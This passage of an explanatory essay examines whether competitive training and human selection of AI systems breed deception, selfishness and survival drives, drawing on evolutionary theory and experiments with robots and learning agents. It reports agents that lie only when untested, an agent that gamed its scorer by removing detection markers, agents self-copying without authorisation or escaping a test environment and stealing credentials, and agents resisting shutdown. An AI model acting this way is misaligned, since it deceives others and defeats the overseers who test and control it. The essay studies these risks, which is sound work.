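Other algorithms are closer to natural selection. *Proximal policy optimization*, or PPO, is a popular policy gradient method that limits how far the policy can move in one update. *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) shows that an idealised version of PPO becomes the replicator equation as the steps become very small. The basic policy gradient also shares some of evolution's resting points. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) cites a proof of this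 for symmetric games, in which both players face the same choices and payoffs. The proof shows that if a strategy can resist invasion by rare alternatives in an evolving population, it is also stable under softmax policy gradient.

Most of these results assume the algorithm can adjust each action's probability separately. In a large neural network, the same weights affect behaviour in many situations, so an agent that learns to bluff about food may also become more likely to bluff about other things. The equation can't predict how far such a habit will spread.

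### What the equation leaves out

Natural selection acts on individuals that reproduce, whereas reward acts on behaviours within one model. If a predator eats a monkey that bluffs well but climbs badly, the monkey's talent for bluffing is lost too. An AI agent with the same mix of skills can get more practice at climbing and keep its ability to bluff. Training can also adjust an agent thousands of times in the time an animal takes to grow up.

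Survival matters to an agent's training only if it affects reward. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step in a game of 100 steps. If a rival eliminates it at step 60, it loses 40 points, so it will learn to avoid being eliminated. If the game awards points only in the first 60 steps, elimination at step 60 doesn't reduce its reward. Either way, the agent keeps its weights and starts the next game. LeCun and Zador were right that AI doesn't automatically acquire a survival instinct, but long games in which rivals can eliminate each other would give an agent reason to learn something like one.

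Agents may also learn lessons about survival that apply only in their training environment. One commenter on *Multi-agent safety* imagined agents that obeyed humans because disobedience meant death in the simulation. Outside the simulation, they would no longer have that reason to obey.

The average in the replicator equation also means different things in the two cases. In a population, it is the average over all competitors, so a strategy's share can shrink just because others improve. For a single learning agent, it is the agent's own average reward, and the agent's learning doesn't depend on what its rivals earn unless the designer makes it do so.

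In the game over a lamp and two books, the choice of reward changes which deal A learns to prefer. One deal gives A 6 points and B 8, and another gives A 4 and B 2. If A's reward is its own points, it learns to prefer the first deal. If its reward is its own points minus B's, the first deal is worth −2 and the second +2, so it learns to prefer the second, even though both agents get fewer points.

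Biologists call it spite when an animal harms itself in order to harm another more. Spite rarely helps an animal in a large population, because it alone suffers the self-inflicted harm while all its other competitors share the benefit of a weakened rival. With only two competitors, the spiteful one gets the whole benefit. A two-player game with relative rewards can therefore favour spite more strongly than natural selection usually does.

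Learning agents can also have a kind of foresight that natural selection lacks. Bouteiller and colleagues simulated populations of 200,000 agents that met in random pairs. Some agents used an ordinary policy gradient, which treats the other agent as fixed, while others predicted how the other agent would learn from the encounter and tried to steer that learning. This foresight promoted cooperation in a game about hunting together but delayed it in a game about fighting over food. An agent that can predict what its rivals will learn could presumably also predict when they will stop believing its bluffs.

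### Are copies allies or rivals?

In self-play, the same weights often control every player. The players are then more alike than identical twins, and evolutionary theory might lead us to expect them to help each other. The biologist W. D. Hamilton explained in 1964 why animals help their relatives. If helping costs the helper *c* offspring and gives the recipient *b* more, a gene for helping can spread when

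*r* × *b* > *c*

where *r* is relatedness, or how much more likely than chance the two animals are to share a gene. This is Hamilton's rule. If *b* is 3 and *c* is 1, helping a full sibling pays, because *r* is 1/2 and 1.5 is more than 1. Helping a first cousin doesn't, because *r* is 1/8. Between identical twins *r* is 1, so helping pays whenever the benefit exceeds the cost.

Self-play usually doesn't work this way, because the algorithm typically credits each player, or "seat", separately. Suppose both seats use one policy, and a seat that helps loses 1 point and gives the other seat 3. If both always help, each gains 2 points. But the update for the first seat treats the second seat's behaviour as fixed, so helping only lowers the first seat's score by a point. The same is true for the second seat, so both updates make helping less likely. The policy learns not to help its own copy, and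 both seats end up with 0 points.

If the designer instead rewards each seat with the two seats' combined points, helping adds 3 − 1 = 2 to the reward, and the policy learns to help. More generally, if each seat's reward is its own points plus *w* times the other's, helping raises the helper's reward when *w* × *b* > *c*. This is Hamilton's rule with the designer's weight *w* in place of relatedness. Separate credit means *w* = 0, joint reward means *w* = 1, and subtracting the other seat's points means *w* = −1.

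Animals' relatedness depends on who their parents are. In training, the designer can use rewards to make identical copies behave like strangers, twins or enemies, and researchers have run experiments that vary relatedness between learning agents. But agents learn nothing from joint reward in a zero-sum game such as Go, because their combined points are always zero, so designers only have a real choice in mixed-motive games.

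In the lamp-and-books game, joint reward would remove A's reason to pretend to want the books, because the trick gives the two agents a total of 12 points (8 for A and 4 for B), while the best honest deal gives them 14.

Joint reward can also help agents when only distrust keeps them from cooperating. In the stag hunt, two hunters earn 4 points each if both hunt a stag. A hunter who hunts a hare earns 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone earns 1. Garrido-Merchán calculated what happens when each agent usually makes the choice that earns it the most points but sometimes makes a mistake. At one intermediate error rate, both hunted hare 85% of the time and both hunted stag only 12% of the time. As mistakes became rarer, they almost always hunted hare.

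This happens because hunting hare is safer. If your partner is equally likely to choose either animal, hunting stag earns you 2.5 points on average and hunting hare earns 3. With joint reward, the averages become 6 for stag and 5 for hare, so stag offers the better outcome and is also the safer choice.

Joint reward has two drawbacks, however. Agents that have no reason to trick each other may also have less need to become clever, much as McNally and colleagues suggested that high relatedness could limit the evolution of intelligence. Joint reward also favours cooperation only among the agents that share it, so two copies that earn points together by fooling a third agent or a person would learn to do that.

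### Copying the winners

Some multi-agent training does involve something like reproduction. In population-based training, which Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, many models learn from reward at the same time. At intervals, the algorithm overwrites a weaker model's weights with those of a stronger one. The copy also inherits settings such as the step size, with small random changes, and then keeps learning. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues describe a related method, Malthusian reinforcement learning, in which groups of agents grow or shrink according to how much reward they earn.

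Population-based training is closer to evolution because it copies or discards whole models. It can also bring back competition that the designer left out of the reward. Suppose ten models play the bargaining game, and each learns from its own points. If one model averages 6 points and the others average 8, the gap doesn't affect its reward. But if the algorithm overwrites the lowest scorers, that model will be among the first replaced. Generosity that lowers a model's score could then disappear from the population, even though no model's reward depended on beating the others.

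Copying also preserves traits that didn't help a model win. If the model that negotiates best also happens to hoard useless objects, its copies will too. The same thing happens in animals when a neutral gene spreads because it sits near a useful one on a chromosome.

Copying the strongest models in a population differs from biological evolution because each copy starts with everything the original has learned, whereas a monkey that learns a trick can't pass it on through its genes. The designer also decides what counts as a strong model. If the measure is the number of fair deals completed, copying the highest-scoring models could make the population more honest.

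### Evolution or a lifetime?

Even if reward and selection can change behaviour in the same way, it isn't clear what motives training would produce. Researchers disagree about whether training corresponds to the evolution of a species or to an individual's learning during its lifetime.

In Ngo's example of the chief executive, the long multi-agent phase corresponds to evolution, and fine-tuning corresponds to learning a job. Natural selection directly favoured almost none of today's jobs, yet people can do them with abilities and drives that evolved for other reasons. Ngo adds in the comments on *Multi-agent safety* that the last 10,000 years of civilisation are much less than 1% of the time since the first mammals. The figure is 0.005% if those mammals lived about 200 million years ago. On this view, fine-tuning would not remove an agent's drive for resources, just as business school does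 not remove a student's hunger.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, rejected this kind of comparison in a 2023 essay, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly outpace the methods that kept it safe. Pope argued that training adjusts an AI's weights directly, while evolution influenced what people know and want only through the genome, which sets up the brain's learning processes and built-in sources of reward. Each person learns from experience, and almost none of that learning passes into the genes. He concluded that training an AI is more like learning within one lifetime than like evolution.

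Pope also reinterpreted the usual evidence that evolved motives go wrong in new conditions. People today behave differently from their distant ancestors, and some researchers treat this as a trained system failing in a new environment. Pope pointed out that modern people grow up in the modern environment, so they and their ancestors are more like two AI systems that start out alike, train on different data, and unsurprisingly behave differently.

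If Pope is right, competitive training is more like a harsh upbringing than like the evolution of hunger. An agent would learn to deceive because its own deceptions had earned reward, and developers could inspect and change those rewards. Later training might also be more likely to change the agent's motives. But an upbringing can have lasting effects too, and people who grow up among liars often remain distrustful for a long time. If gathering resources earned reward in every situation the agent met, it would have had no chance to learn when to stop.

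Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, also prefers the comparison with lifetime learning but finds it less reassuring. In his 2022 essay series, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, he argued that people's kindness depends partly on innate social drives, which evolution built into the brain's reward system. An AI's reward function would have to supply something equivalent, and nobody yet knows how to write it. On his view, an AI could become callous without competing with anyone.

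Training can also correspond to evolution if an agent learns during an episode while its weights stay fixed. In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), Jane Wang and colleagues trained a neural network with memory on many small gambling tasks, each with different odds. With its weights then frozen, the network could explore a new task and settle on the better option. Training had produced a second learning process, somewhat as evolution produced brains that can learn. Competitive training could give such an agent lasting tendencies that shape what it later learns about each new partner.

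Pope's comparison is closer for a single model whose weights change in response to reward, while Ngo's becomes more plausible when training copies whole models or produces agents that keep learning on their own. Ngo's prediction also requires an agent with a long-term goal, and the replicator equation doesn't describe goals. It tracks how often an agent bluffs, which could be the same for an agent that bluffs out of simple habit and one that wants power and has worked out that bluffing will help.

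## Does it matter that people choose which AI systems are kept and copied?

In population-based training, the developer decides what makes a model worth copying. Companies do something similar after training when they build on products that sell and drop those that don't. LeCun and Zador found it reassuring that AI had never gone through natural selection. If this copying and discarding amounts to natural selection, that reason for reassurance no longer holds, even for AI that never trained against rivals. But selection by people can also produce obedience, as it has in sheepdogs, which generally do what shepherds tell them.

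### Three conditions for natural selection

Hendrycks uses the geneticist Richard Lewontin's definition of natural selection, which requires only that the members of a population vary, that later members resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread faster than others. The definition doesn't mention genes or living things, so it can apply to software.

Hendrycks thinks AI will easily meet all three conditions. Armies, companies and private users want different things from an agent, so they will adapt general models in different ways. New systems will resemble old ones because developers reuse designs, data and training environments, even when they train a model from scratch. Popular systems will spread because customers adopt them and rival companies imitate them.

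He expects the systems that spread most to be selfish, by which he means they behave in ways that help them spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mother ready to mate sooner, and a lion that spared the cubs would father fewer of his own. In the equivalent case for AI, some companies tell their agents never to break the law, while less scrupulous companies tell theirs only not to get caught. An agent allowed to break the law has more options, so it will sometimes earn more, and competitors will copy it.

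Hendrycks gives similar arguments for other traits. If switching off an agent would disrupt a company's daily work, it will probably outlast one that is easy to remove. An agent can also spread by seeming more useful than it is, since people reward answers they believe to be true. In each case, the people choosing between agents either don't notice the bad trait or put up with it.

### What dog breeders select for

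In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions but object that dog breeding meets them too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and breeders let some dogs have more offspring than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because breeders have often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks uses a definition broad enough to include breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only when nobody guides the selection.

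An equation that Hendrycks cites, the Price equation, shows what is missing from his argument. If copies are exact, it says that

change in the average trait = covariance of *w* and *z* / average *w*

where *z* is an individual's value for the trait and *w* is the number of copies it leaves. Suppose half of all AI systems are docile (*z* = 1) and half are not (*z* = 0). If people make three copies of each docile system and one of each of the others, the covariance is 0.5 and the average *w* is 2, so average docility rises by 0.25, from 0.5 to 0.75. If they make three copies of each unruly system and one of each docile one, it falls to 0.25. The equation describes both outcomes equally well, so Hendrycks needs a separate reason to think that selfish systems will leave more copies.

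Boudry and Friederich prefer a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree. In the clearest cases, copying is accurate but not perfect, most changes are small, and success depends on an individual's own characteristics. Most computer viruses are a marginal case, because some spread more than others but their copies don't vary. AI development also differs from the clearest cases, because companies borrow ideas from competitors, which mixes the lines of descent, and engineers can redesign a system all at once.

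Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is how far intelligent agents direct the selection. They call AI "domesticated" as long as people control which systems get copied. Domesticated AI can still be dangerous. Breeders have made some dogs vicious towards strangers or other animals, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

Competition might still push companies into selecting traits that none of them wants. Boudry and Friederich reply that airlines also compete, yet flying has become much safer, partly because of regulation and partly because an airline with a bad safety record loses passengers. The comparison is less reassuring when the customer doesn't see the harm or doesn't suffer it. If an agent gets its owner a good price by lying to a supplier, the owner may be happy with the agent, and the supplier has no say in whether the owner keeps using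 it.

Another objection is that an AI system might work out what people are selecting for and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that this assumes the system is already selfish, which is what Hendrycks was trying to explain. They add that natural selection would be responsible only if selfishness built up over many generations without developers managing to select against it. The charge of circularity is fair against Hendrycks but weaker against Ngo, because Ngo's imaginary chief executive acquires its motives among rivals in training, before anyone selects it for good conduct.

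A domestic animal "goes feral" when it escapes human control and chooses its own mates. Boudry and Friederich concede that if AI systems similarly copied themselves without supervision, varied, and competed for computing power and money over many generations, they would probably seek dominance and resist being switched off. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this could be gravely dangerous.

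### Is AI about to go feral?

In April 2026, two biologists and an AI researcher, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, warned in *Evolvable AI* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) that this might happen. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. These correspond closely to domesticated and feral AI. Müller and colleagues say that selfish replication in an ecosystem reliably produces cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even among very simple programs.

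Tierra, a simulation from the early 1990s, is the standard example. It contains short programs that copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasitic programs soon evolved. They had lost the instructions for copying themselves and used their neighbours' instead, though nobody had designed them or rewarded them for doing so.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a recent system for improving AI coding agents, is harder to classify. It picks an agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite the agent's code, and tests the new version. The changes can also make the agent better at rewriting code. Müller and colleagues think methods like this are moving towards an ecosystem. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, disagrees because people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents produce offspring.

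Müller and colleagues also think the comparison with farm animals is falsely reassuring. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they argue that farmers selected for traits such as the taste of milk, which don't affect whether people can control a cow. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, and people can control other species because they have more of it. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming any harder to control. That shows that skill alone doesn't create a wish to dominate, but a chess program can only choose moves on a board, so it is weak evidence about an agent that can send messages, spend money and run code.

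They also disagree about who the breeder is. When a company releases a model's weights, thousands of people can modify and copy it, and Müller and colleagues think this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Some users may prefer versions that hold people's attention or evade filters, even if the original developer selected for docility. Boudry answers that dogs and crops also had thousands of breeders with different tastes. He argues that people who select an AI for bad purposes are still selecting it, and that the harm comes from their intentions. This is a reasonable way to assign blame, but it doesn't make the resulting AI less manipulative.

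Boudry condensed his answer into a PNAS commentary, *Domesticated, not feral* (July 2026), which argued that Müller and colleagues had overstated how close AI was to a dangerous Darwinian regime. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or did so without authorisation by exploiting security flaws in other computers. They acknowledged that evolution had not produced these abilities, but said the abilities could allow a transition to an ecosystem.

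Self-copying alone doesn't meet Lewontin's conditions. A model that makes perfect copies of its weights is like a computer virus that spreads without varying. The copies would evolve only if they had heritable differences that affected how well they spread. A reader of another Boudry essay pointed to the 2026 intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face, in which agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and stole credentials. That was a serious loss of control over the agents' actions, but it didn't mean that the agents had begun to determine which models OpenAI would keep or train next.

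Müller and colleagues argue that if AI went feral, trying to eliminate it could make it more resilient, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry agrees, but he expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, rather than a final defeat for humans. Both would ban the release of self-replicating agents. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and colleagues want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised, absolute and complete. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but say that regulators can't apply it until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

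### The breeder who sees only the score

Multi-agent training is a breeder scenario by these definitions, since the developer chooses the game, the reward and which models to copy. But the other agents also affect which behaviour succeeds.

Suppose a developer trains a population of models on the lamp-and-books game and copies those that earn the most points. A model in A's position earns 6 points from the best honest deal. If it pretends to want the books, it earns 8 when the trick works and, we can assume, nothing when its partner detects the trick and refuses to trade. Deceit then earns more on average if it works in over 75% of games. The developer sets the points, but whether the trick works 60% or 90% of the time depends on how gullible the other models are. At 90%, a deceptive model averages 7.2 points and gets copied ahead of the honest ones. To a developer who looks only at the scores,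 it seems to be a better negotiator.

Choosing which AI systems to keep and copy is close to what Charles Darwin called "unconscious selection". Boudry and Friederich recall that he placed it between deliberate breeding and natural selection. People who keep their best animals can change a breed without meaning to, and a developer who keeps the best AI negotiators can select for lying in the same way.

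Boudry and Friederich also discuss an example from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined an army that puts millions of robots in a walled jungle, where they fight for control of a factory and the winners reproduce. Boudry and Friederich treat this as a truly Darwinian contest, even though people built the wall and the factory and wanted better soldiers. Multi-agent training is less extreme, because the developer can inspect the agents, change the reward or stop the contest. But it resembles the jungle to the extent that the agents' success against each other determines which ones survive.

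In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that a language model's lies only look like deception, because the model's propagation doesn't depend on fooling anyone. He thinks a genuinely Darwinian case would need deceptive agents to outcompete honest ones over many generations and pass on their deceptiveness. The population of negotiators could meet that standard without any of the models going feral. Training that adjusts a single model's weights involves no generations, but it can also favour deceptive behaviour.

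People continue to select AI systems after training ends. The survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists selection pressures as one of seven risk factors, and includes pressures from both training and the choices of people who deploy and use the agents. These pressures could reinforce each other. For example, customers who choose the negotiating agent that gets them the best deals may favour the same deceptive models that did best in training. Such an agent could obey its owner perfectly and still deceive others.

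### Breeding for honesty, or for looking honest

A developer who knows that models may lie can select against lying. Suppose that out of 100 models, 60 are honest, 30 lie openly, and 10 lie only when they are not being tested. Testing them all and discarding every model caught lying removes the 30 open liars, which is progress. But the 10 hidden liars then make up 14% of the remaining 70 models, up from 10%.

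Whether hidden liars then spread depends on how much lying helps them and how often the developer catches it. If they leave 5% more copies than honest models in each generation, and the developer never catches them, they will make up half the population after about 37 generations. If the developer catches and discards just under 5% of them in each generation, their share stays the same, and at 10% it shrinks. But if lying gives a model 50% more copies, the developer has to catch a third of the liars in every generation to keep their share from growing.

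These figures are invented, but they support Boudry and Friederich's view that even imperfect selection can keep a population docile when deceit brings only a small advantage. The calculation also assumes a constant detection rate, but the rate may fall because an imperfect test can select for better concealment, as punishment can in a group that is bad at detecting cheats.

In their reply, Müller and colleagues raise the related problem that as AI systems become more complex, developers will inevitably judge them by their behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to rule out. For example, if a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3 in 10,000 at the usual 95% confidence limit. Over 10 million uses, that rate would mean about 3,000 failures. The estimate also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which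 isn't true if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

Boudry replies that dog breeders also judged animals by their behaviour for millennia, without knowing the underlying genetics. That is true, but a dog probably can't work out the breeder's criteria and pretend to meet them until the inspection is over. Breeders also live with their dogs, whereas developers may see only a tiny sample of a model's behaviour.

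Automatic scoring avoids the problem of a gullible judge, but models can exploit the scoring too. Sakana AI, a company that helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine, reported trying to use the system to stop agents from falsely claiming to have run software tests. Although people had chosen the goal and controlled the copying, one agent scored well without doing what they wanted, by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect false claims.

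Developers of multi-agent training have one advantage over most judges of honesty because they know the facts of the world they built. In the lamp-and-books game, they know exactly how much A values each object, so a program could compare A's messages with those values and discard any model that states a falsehood. The program would catch A falsely claiming to care mainly about the books, but it would be much less likely to catch A hesitating for a few rounds before giving up a book it never much wanted. If hesitating still won A the lamp, the developer would end up copying the models that hesitated most convincingly.

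## What have agents learned when trained against each other from scratch?

The negotiators that spread because they lie well are hypothetical, but researchers have seen misleading signals emerge in real experiments. The experiments most useful for premise 3 start with random weights and use no human text, so the agents can't have learned to lie by copying people, as a language model might.

### Robots around a feeding spot

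Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, evolved small robots in a simulated arena three metres square. The arena contained a food source and a poison source, both glowing red. A robot could tell them apart only at very close range, by the colour of the paper underneath. It gained a point for every 50 milliseconds at the food and lost one for every 50 milliseconds at the poison. Ten robots shared the arena, but only eight could fit around the food.

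Each robot could also switch on a ring of blue light that the others could see. Using the light carried no penalty, and the light had no built-in meaning. A robot that lit up at the food would help the others find the food, and they might then push that robot away from it.

Each robot was controlled by a very simple neural network whose 30 connection strengths stayed fixed during the robot's life. After each generation, the researchers selected 200 of the 1,000 robots and produced the next generation from their genomes, with some mixing and mutation. They ran 500 generations in 20 separate populations for each of four conditions. The conditions varied whether the ten robots in a colony were genetically identical or unrelated, and whether the researchers selected the best individuals or all the robots in the best colonies.

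| Robots in a colony | Who reproduced | Where robots tended to light up | Foraging, compared with colonies that had no blue light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Best colonies | Near the food in 12 populations, near the poison in 8 | Better |
| Identical | Best individuals | Near the food or the poison, depending on the population | Better |
| Unrelated | Best colonies | Near the food or the poison, depending on the population | Better |
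| Unrelated | Best individuals | Far from the food, in all 20 populations | Worse |

Only the last condition produced misleading signals. Its robots lit up away from the food, yet in 17 of the 20 populations they were still drawn to blue light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that this attraction began before the deceit. Early robots flashed at random, but because they gathered at the food, most of the blue light came from there, and heading for it was a good way to find food. Once most robots did this, a robot could reduce the crowd at the food by lighting up somewhere else. McNally and Jackson's deceivers depend on cooperators in much the same way.

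These signals don't quite fit Whiten and Byrne's definition of tactical deception, which requires deceptive use to be much rarer than honest use. The robots routinely lit up in the wrong place. They also had no representation of what other robots believed, and thirty numbers could hardly have encoded one.

The other three conditions matter just as much for AI training. Selecting whole colonies made even unrelated robots signal usefully, so a designer may be able to get honesty by choosing what to reward. Identical robots also signalled usefully when selection picked individuals. A genome that made its carrier light up at the food also raised the scores of nine other robots with the same genome, so selection spread it. That result doesn't carry over to ordinary self-play, where each agent is rewarded only for its own results and gets nothing for helping the others.

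### Mostly, they hid

Two years later, the same laboratory looked more closely at unrelated robots under individual selection. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, found that the robots mainly evolved to conceal information.

The researchers first forced the robots to flash their blue lights at random half the time. Blue light soon became brighter near the food than elsewhere because robots gathered there, and after the ninth generation the robots were significantly attracted to it. In a second experiment, the researchers let the use of the light evolve. They measured how well blue light indicated the direction of the food, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The score peaked at only 0.12, in generation 16, and then fell sharply for about 30 generations. By the end, 61.5% of the robots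 never lit up at the food.

However, concealment never became complete, and 11.2% of the robots still lit up more than half the time they were at the food. As more robots hid, blue light became less useful and the others followed it less. A robot that lit up at the food then attracted fewer competitors, which weakened the pressure to hide. Average attraction to blue light settled at 0.06, compared with 0.2 when the flashing was random, and about a third of the robots avoided the light.

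This was an arms race of a sort, but it ended in a stalemate instead of producing ever more cunning robots. Humphrey's ratchet works only if each side can respond to the other with a cleverer strategy, and a robot that can only light up or stay dark, and approach or keep away, soon runs out of new strategies.

Mitri, Floreano and Keller, in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, then evolved 30 populations at each of five levels of relatedness, which they set by mixing different numbers of clones into groups of eight. The more closely related the robots were, the more reliably their light indicated the food (correlation 0.58) and the better they foraged (0.64). When the researchers made robots blind to the blue light, relatedness no longer had a significant effect on foraging, which is good evidence that the signals caused the difference. Among unrelated robots, those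 that could see the light foraged worse than those that couldn't.

How often the robots signalled was a poor guide to how honest their signals were. Populations that used the light more foraged better when the robots were identical but worse when they were unrelated. Someone monitoring AI agents would have the same problem if they counted messages without checking whether they were true.

### Giving learning agents relatives

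The robots evolved and never learned from reward during their lives. For agents that do learn, the designer has to put relatedness into the reward, which is what Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2022), in *Inclusive Rewards as a First Step Towards Evolutionary Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, did. They gave each agent a string of made-up genes and let *h* be the fraction of positions at which two agents' genes match. An agent's reward in each game was:

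its own points + *h* × its partner's points

In the main experiment, 64 agents, each with a different string of six genes, repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma with one another. Cooperating reduced an agent's reward by *c* and increased its partner's by *b*. Each agent kept a running estimate of how much reward it got from cooperating and from defecting with each partner, and usually chose the one with the higher estimate. Agents could recognise their partners but couldn't see their genes.

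The agents learned to cooperate with partners for whom *h*, the fraction of genes they shared, was greater than *c*/*b*, where *c* is what the cooperator loses and *b* is what its partner gains. This is what Hamilton's rule predicts. With ordinary rewards, they all defected. Suppose *c* is 40% of *b*, and three agents have the genes 000000, 000111 and 111111. The middle agent shares half its genes with each of the others and cooperates with both, while the other two share none and defect against each other. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, a 2025 version of the work, emphasises that fixed teams can't produce such overlapping loyalties.

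In a second experiment, the agents could no longer recognise partners and were placed in eight communities, each of eight genetically identical agents. They cooperated more when most of their partners came from their own community. Similarly, according to *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots*, robots that learn from each other in groups can give up some of their own chances of survival to help robots with which they share information.

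The match with Hamilton's rule isn't very surprising, since the rule is built into the reward. The experiment still usefully confirms that independent learners discover when cooperating increases their reward, and that a designer can adjust the level of cooperation almost continuously. But the agents couldn't send signals, so the experiment can't show whether inclusive rewards would have stopped them from lying. Rosseau and colleagues expect that agents with such rewards would develop an arms race of strategies in a more complex environment, but this is still a hypothesis.

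### Forts, ramps and boxes

The best-known arms race between learning agents took place in a game of hide-and-seek at OpenAI. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2020) describes the game, in which one to three hiders played against one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place. At each time step, every hider earned 1 point if all the hiders were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite reward. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers couldn't move and nobody scored, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

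All the agents shared one policy, which they trained by self-play with PPO. They received no reward for touching a box or a ramp, but over hundreds of millions of games they went through six phases:

| Games played, approximately | What the agents had learned |
|---|---|
| Early training | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place |
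| 100 million | Seekers push ramps against the shelters and jump in |
| 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them |
| 380 million | Seekers use a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then ride the box to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth phase to be the last. Agents could ride boxes only because of a quirk in the simulation, which let them push themselves along even when they weren't on the ground.

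The contest between the teams was zero-sum, yet none of the six strategies involved deception, so strong competition can produce skill without producing deceit. The agents couldn't send messages, and a locked ramp stops a seeker whatever the seeker believes. A hider could have feinted in one direction and run in another, but building a better shelter was evidently more rewarding.

The skill also depended partly on cooperation. Teammates shared their reward, and hiders learned to bring separate boxes to the same building site. Teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes during preparation than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

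To see whether the agents had become more capable in general, the researchers gave them other tasks involving skills such as memory for hidden objects, navigation and building. On several of these, agents that had played hide-and-seek learned faster or ended up better than agents that started from scratch or had trained through curiosity-driven exploration, but the differences weren't large. Baker and colleagues think the skills were too closely tied to the original game to adapt easily. Developers have since got much more general tool use from models trained on human text than from games like this one.

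### Does company help agents learn?

A more recent test gave agents a wider range of tasks. Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025), in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, introduced Multi-Agent Craftax, a simplified game similar to Minecraft. Four agents gather materials, make tools, find food and fight zombies. There are 22 achievements, such as placing a furnace or making an iron pickaxe, and an agent earns 1 point the first time it reaches each one in a game. It also gains or loses a little reward when its health changes.

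The researchers first placed a learner among agents that had already mastered much of the game. Learners that could watch these experts averaged 14.4 achievements, while learners that couldn't see them averaged 15.4. Learners that could watch the experts and were also trained to predict what others would do, an existing method for encouraging social learning, averaged 15.4. None of these differences exceeded the margin of error.

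The experts averaged only 15.8 achievements, and a learner that couldn't see them was almost as good, so learners had little to gain by watching. The result therefore doesn't show that experts are useless to learners. A fairer test would use much better experts or stop the training earlier.

The researchers also compared groups of beginners with beginners that trained alone. Their overall scores were similar, but the groups were more likely to reach some of the harder achievements, such as collecting coal. This seems to be because agents could skip a step by using crafting tables that others had placed. When an agent used a table, another agent had placed it more than 90% of the time, compared with the 75% expected by chance in a group of four. Sharing tables helps agents get further, but it is very different from the cognitive arms race that Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues describe.

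When Ye and colleagues increased competition by giving agents 1 point for attacking another agent and taking away half a point for being attacked, the agents kept further apart and reached fewer achievements. Achievements also fell when all four agents shared one reward, probably because this made it harder for each agent to learn which of its own actions had helped.

Under competition, agents may have spent their time fighting because an attack earned as much reward as an achievement and didn't require any tools. In hide-and-seek, by contrast, the surest way to beat the other team was to get better at using boxes and ramps. Rivalry seems to build a skill when that skill is the way to win, but premise 1 would need a stronger claim to hold for AI. Similarly, McNally and colleagues' evolved networks grew only when remembering a partner's behaviour gave them an advantage.

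### When does misleading a rival pay?

Hide-and-seek and Craftax gave agents few ways to deceive each other, which is a common problem. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) notes that earlier studies of deception among learning agents mostly used settings where the agents could do little to influence one another.

Board games with hidden information are an exception. In Stratego, each player can see where the opponent's pieces are but not how strong they are. DeepMind's program DeepNash, which Julien Perolat and colleagues described in 2022, learned to play and to bluff by playing against itself, without studying human games. It would sometimes chase a strong piece with a weak one, as if the weak piece were stronger. The opponent could check only by attacking, and would lose a piece if the threat was real.

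The robots and DeepNash both had interests that conflicted with those of other agents, and both had information the others lacked. Both could also act in ways that the others would respond to but couldn't easily check. The robots couldn't recognise a companion that had misled them before, so misleading others couldn't damage a robot's reputation.

The evidence is much better for some of these features than for others. Floreano and colleagues varied the conflict of interest directly, and the Swiss experiments also removed the signal by disabling the light or making robots blind to it. The experiments didn't vary how well robots could detect a misleading companion, so the claim that detection matters depends more on theory.

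Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026) provide some of that theory in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*. They study opponents that predict a player's next move only from how often the player has made each move. The "deception bonus" is how much more a player can earn by exploiting this than by choosing its moves with the same odds in every round.

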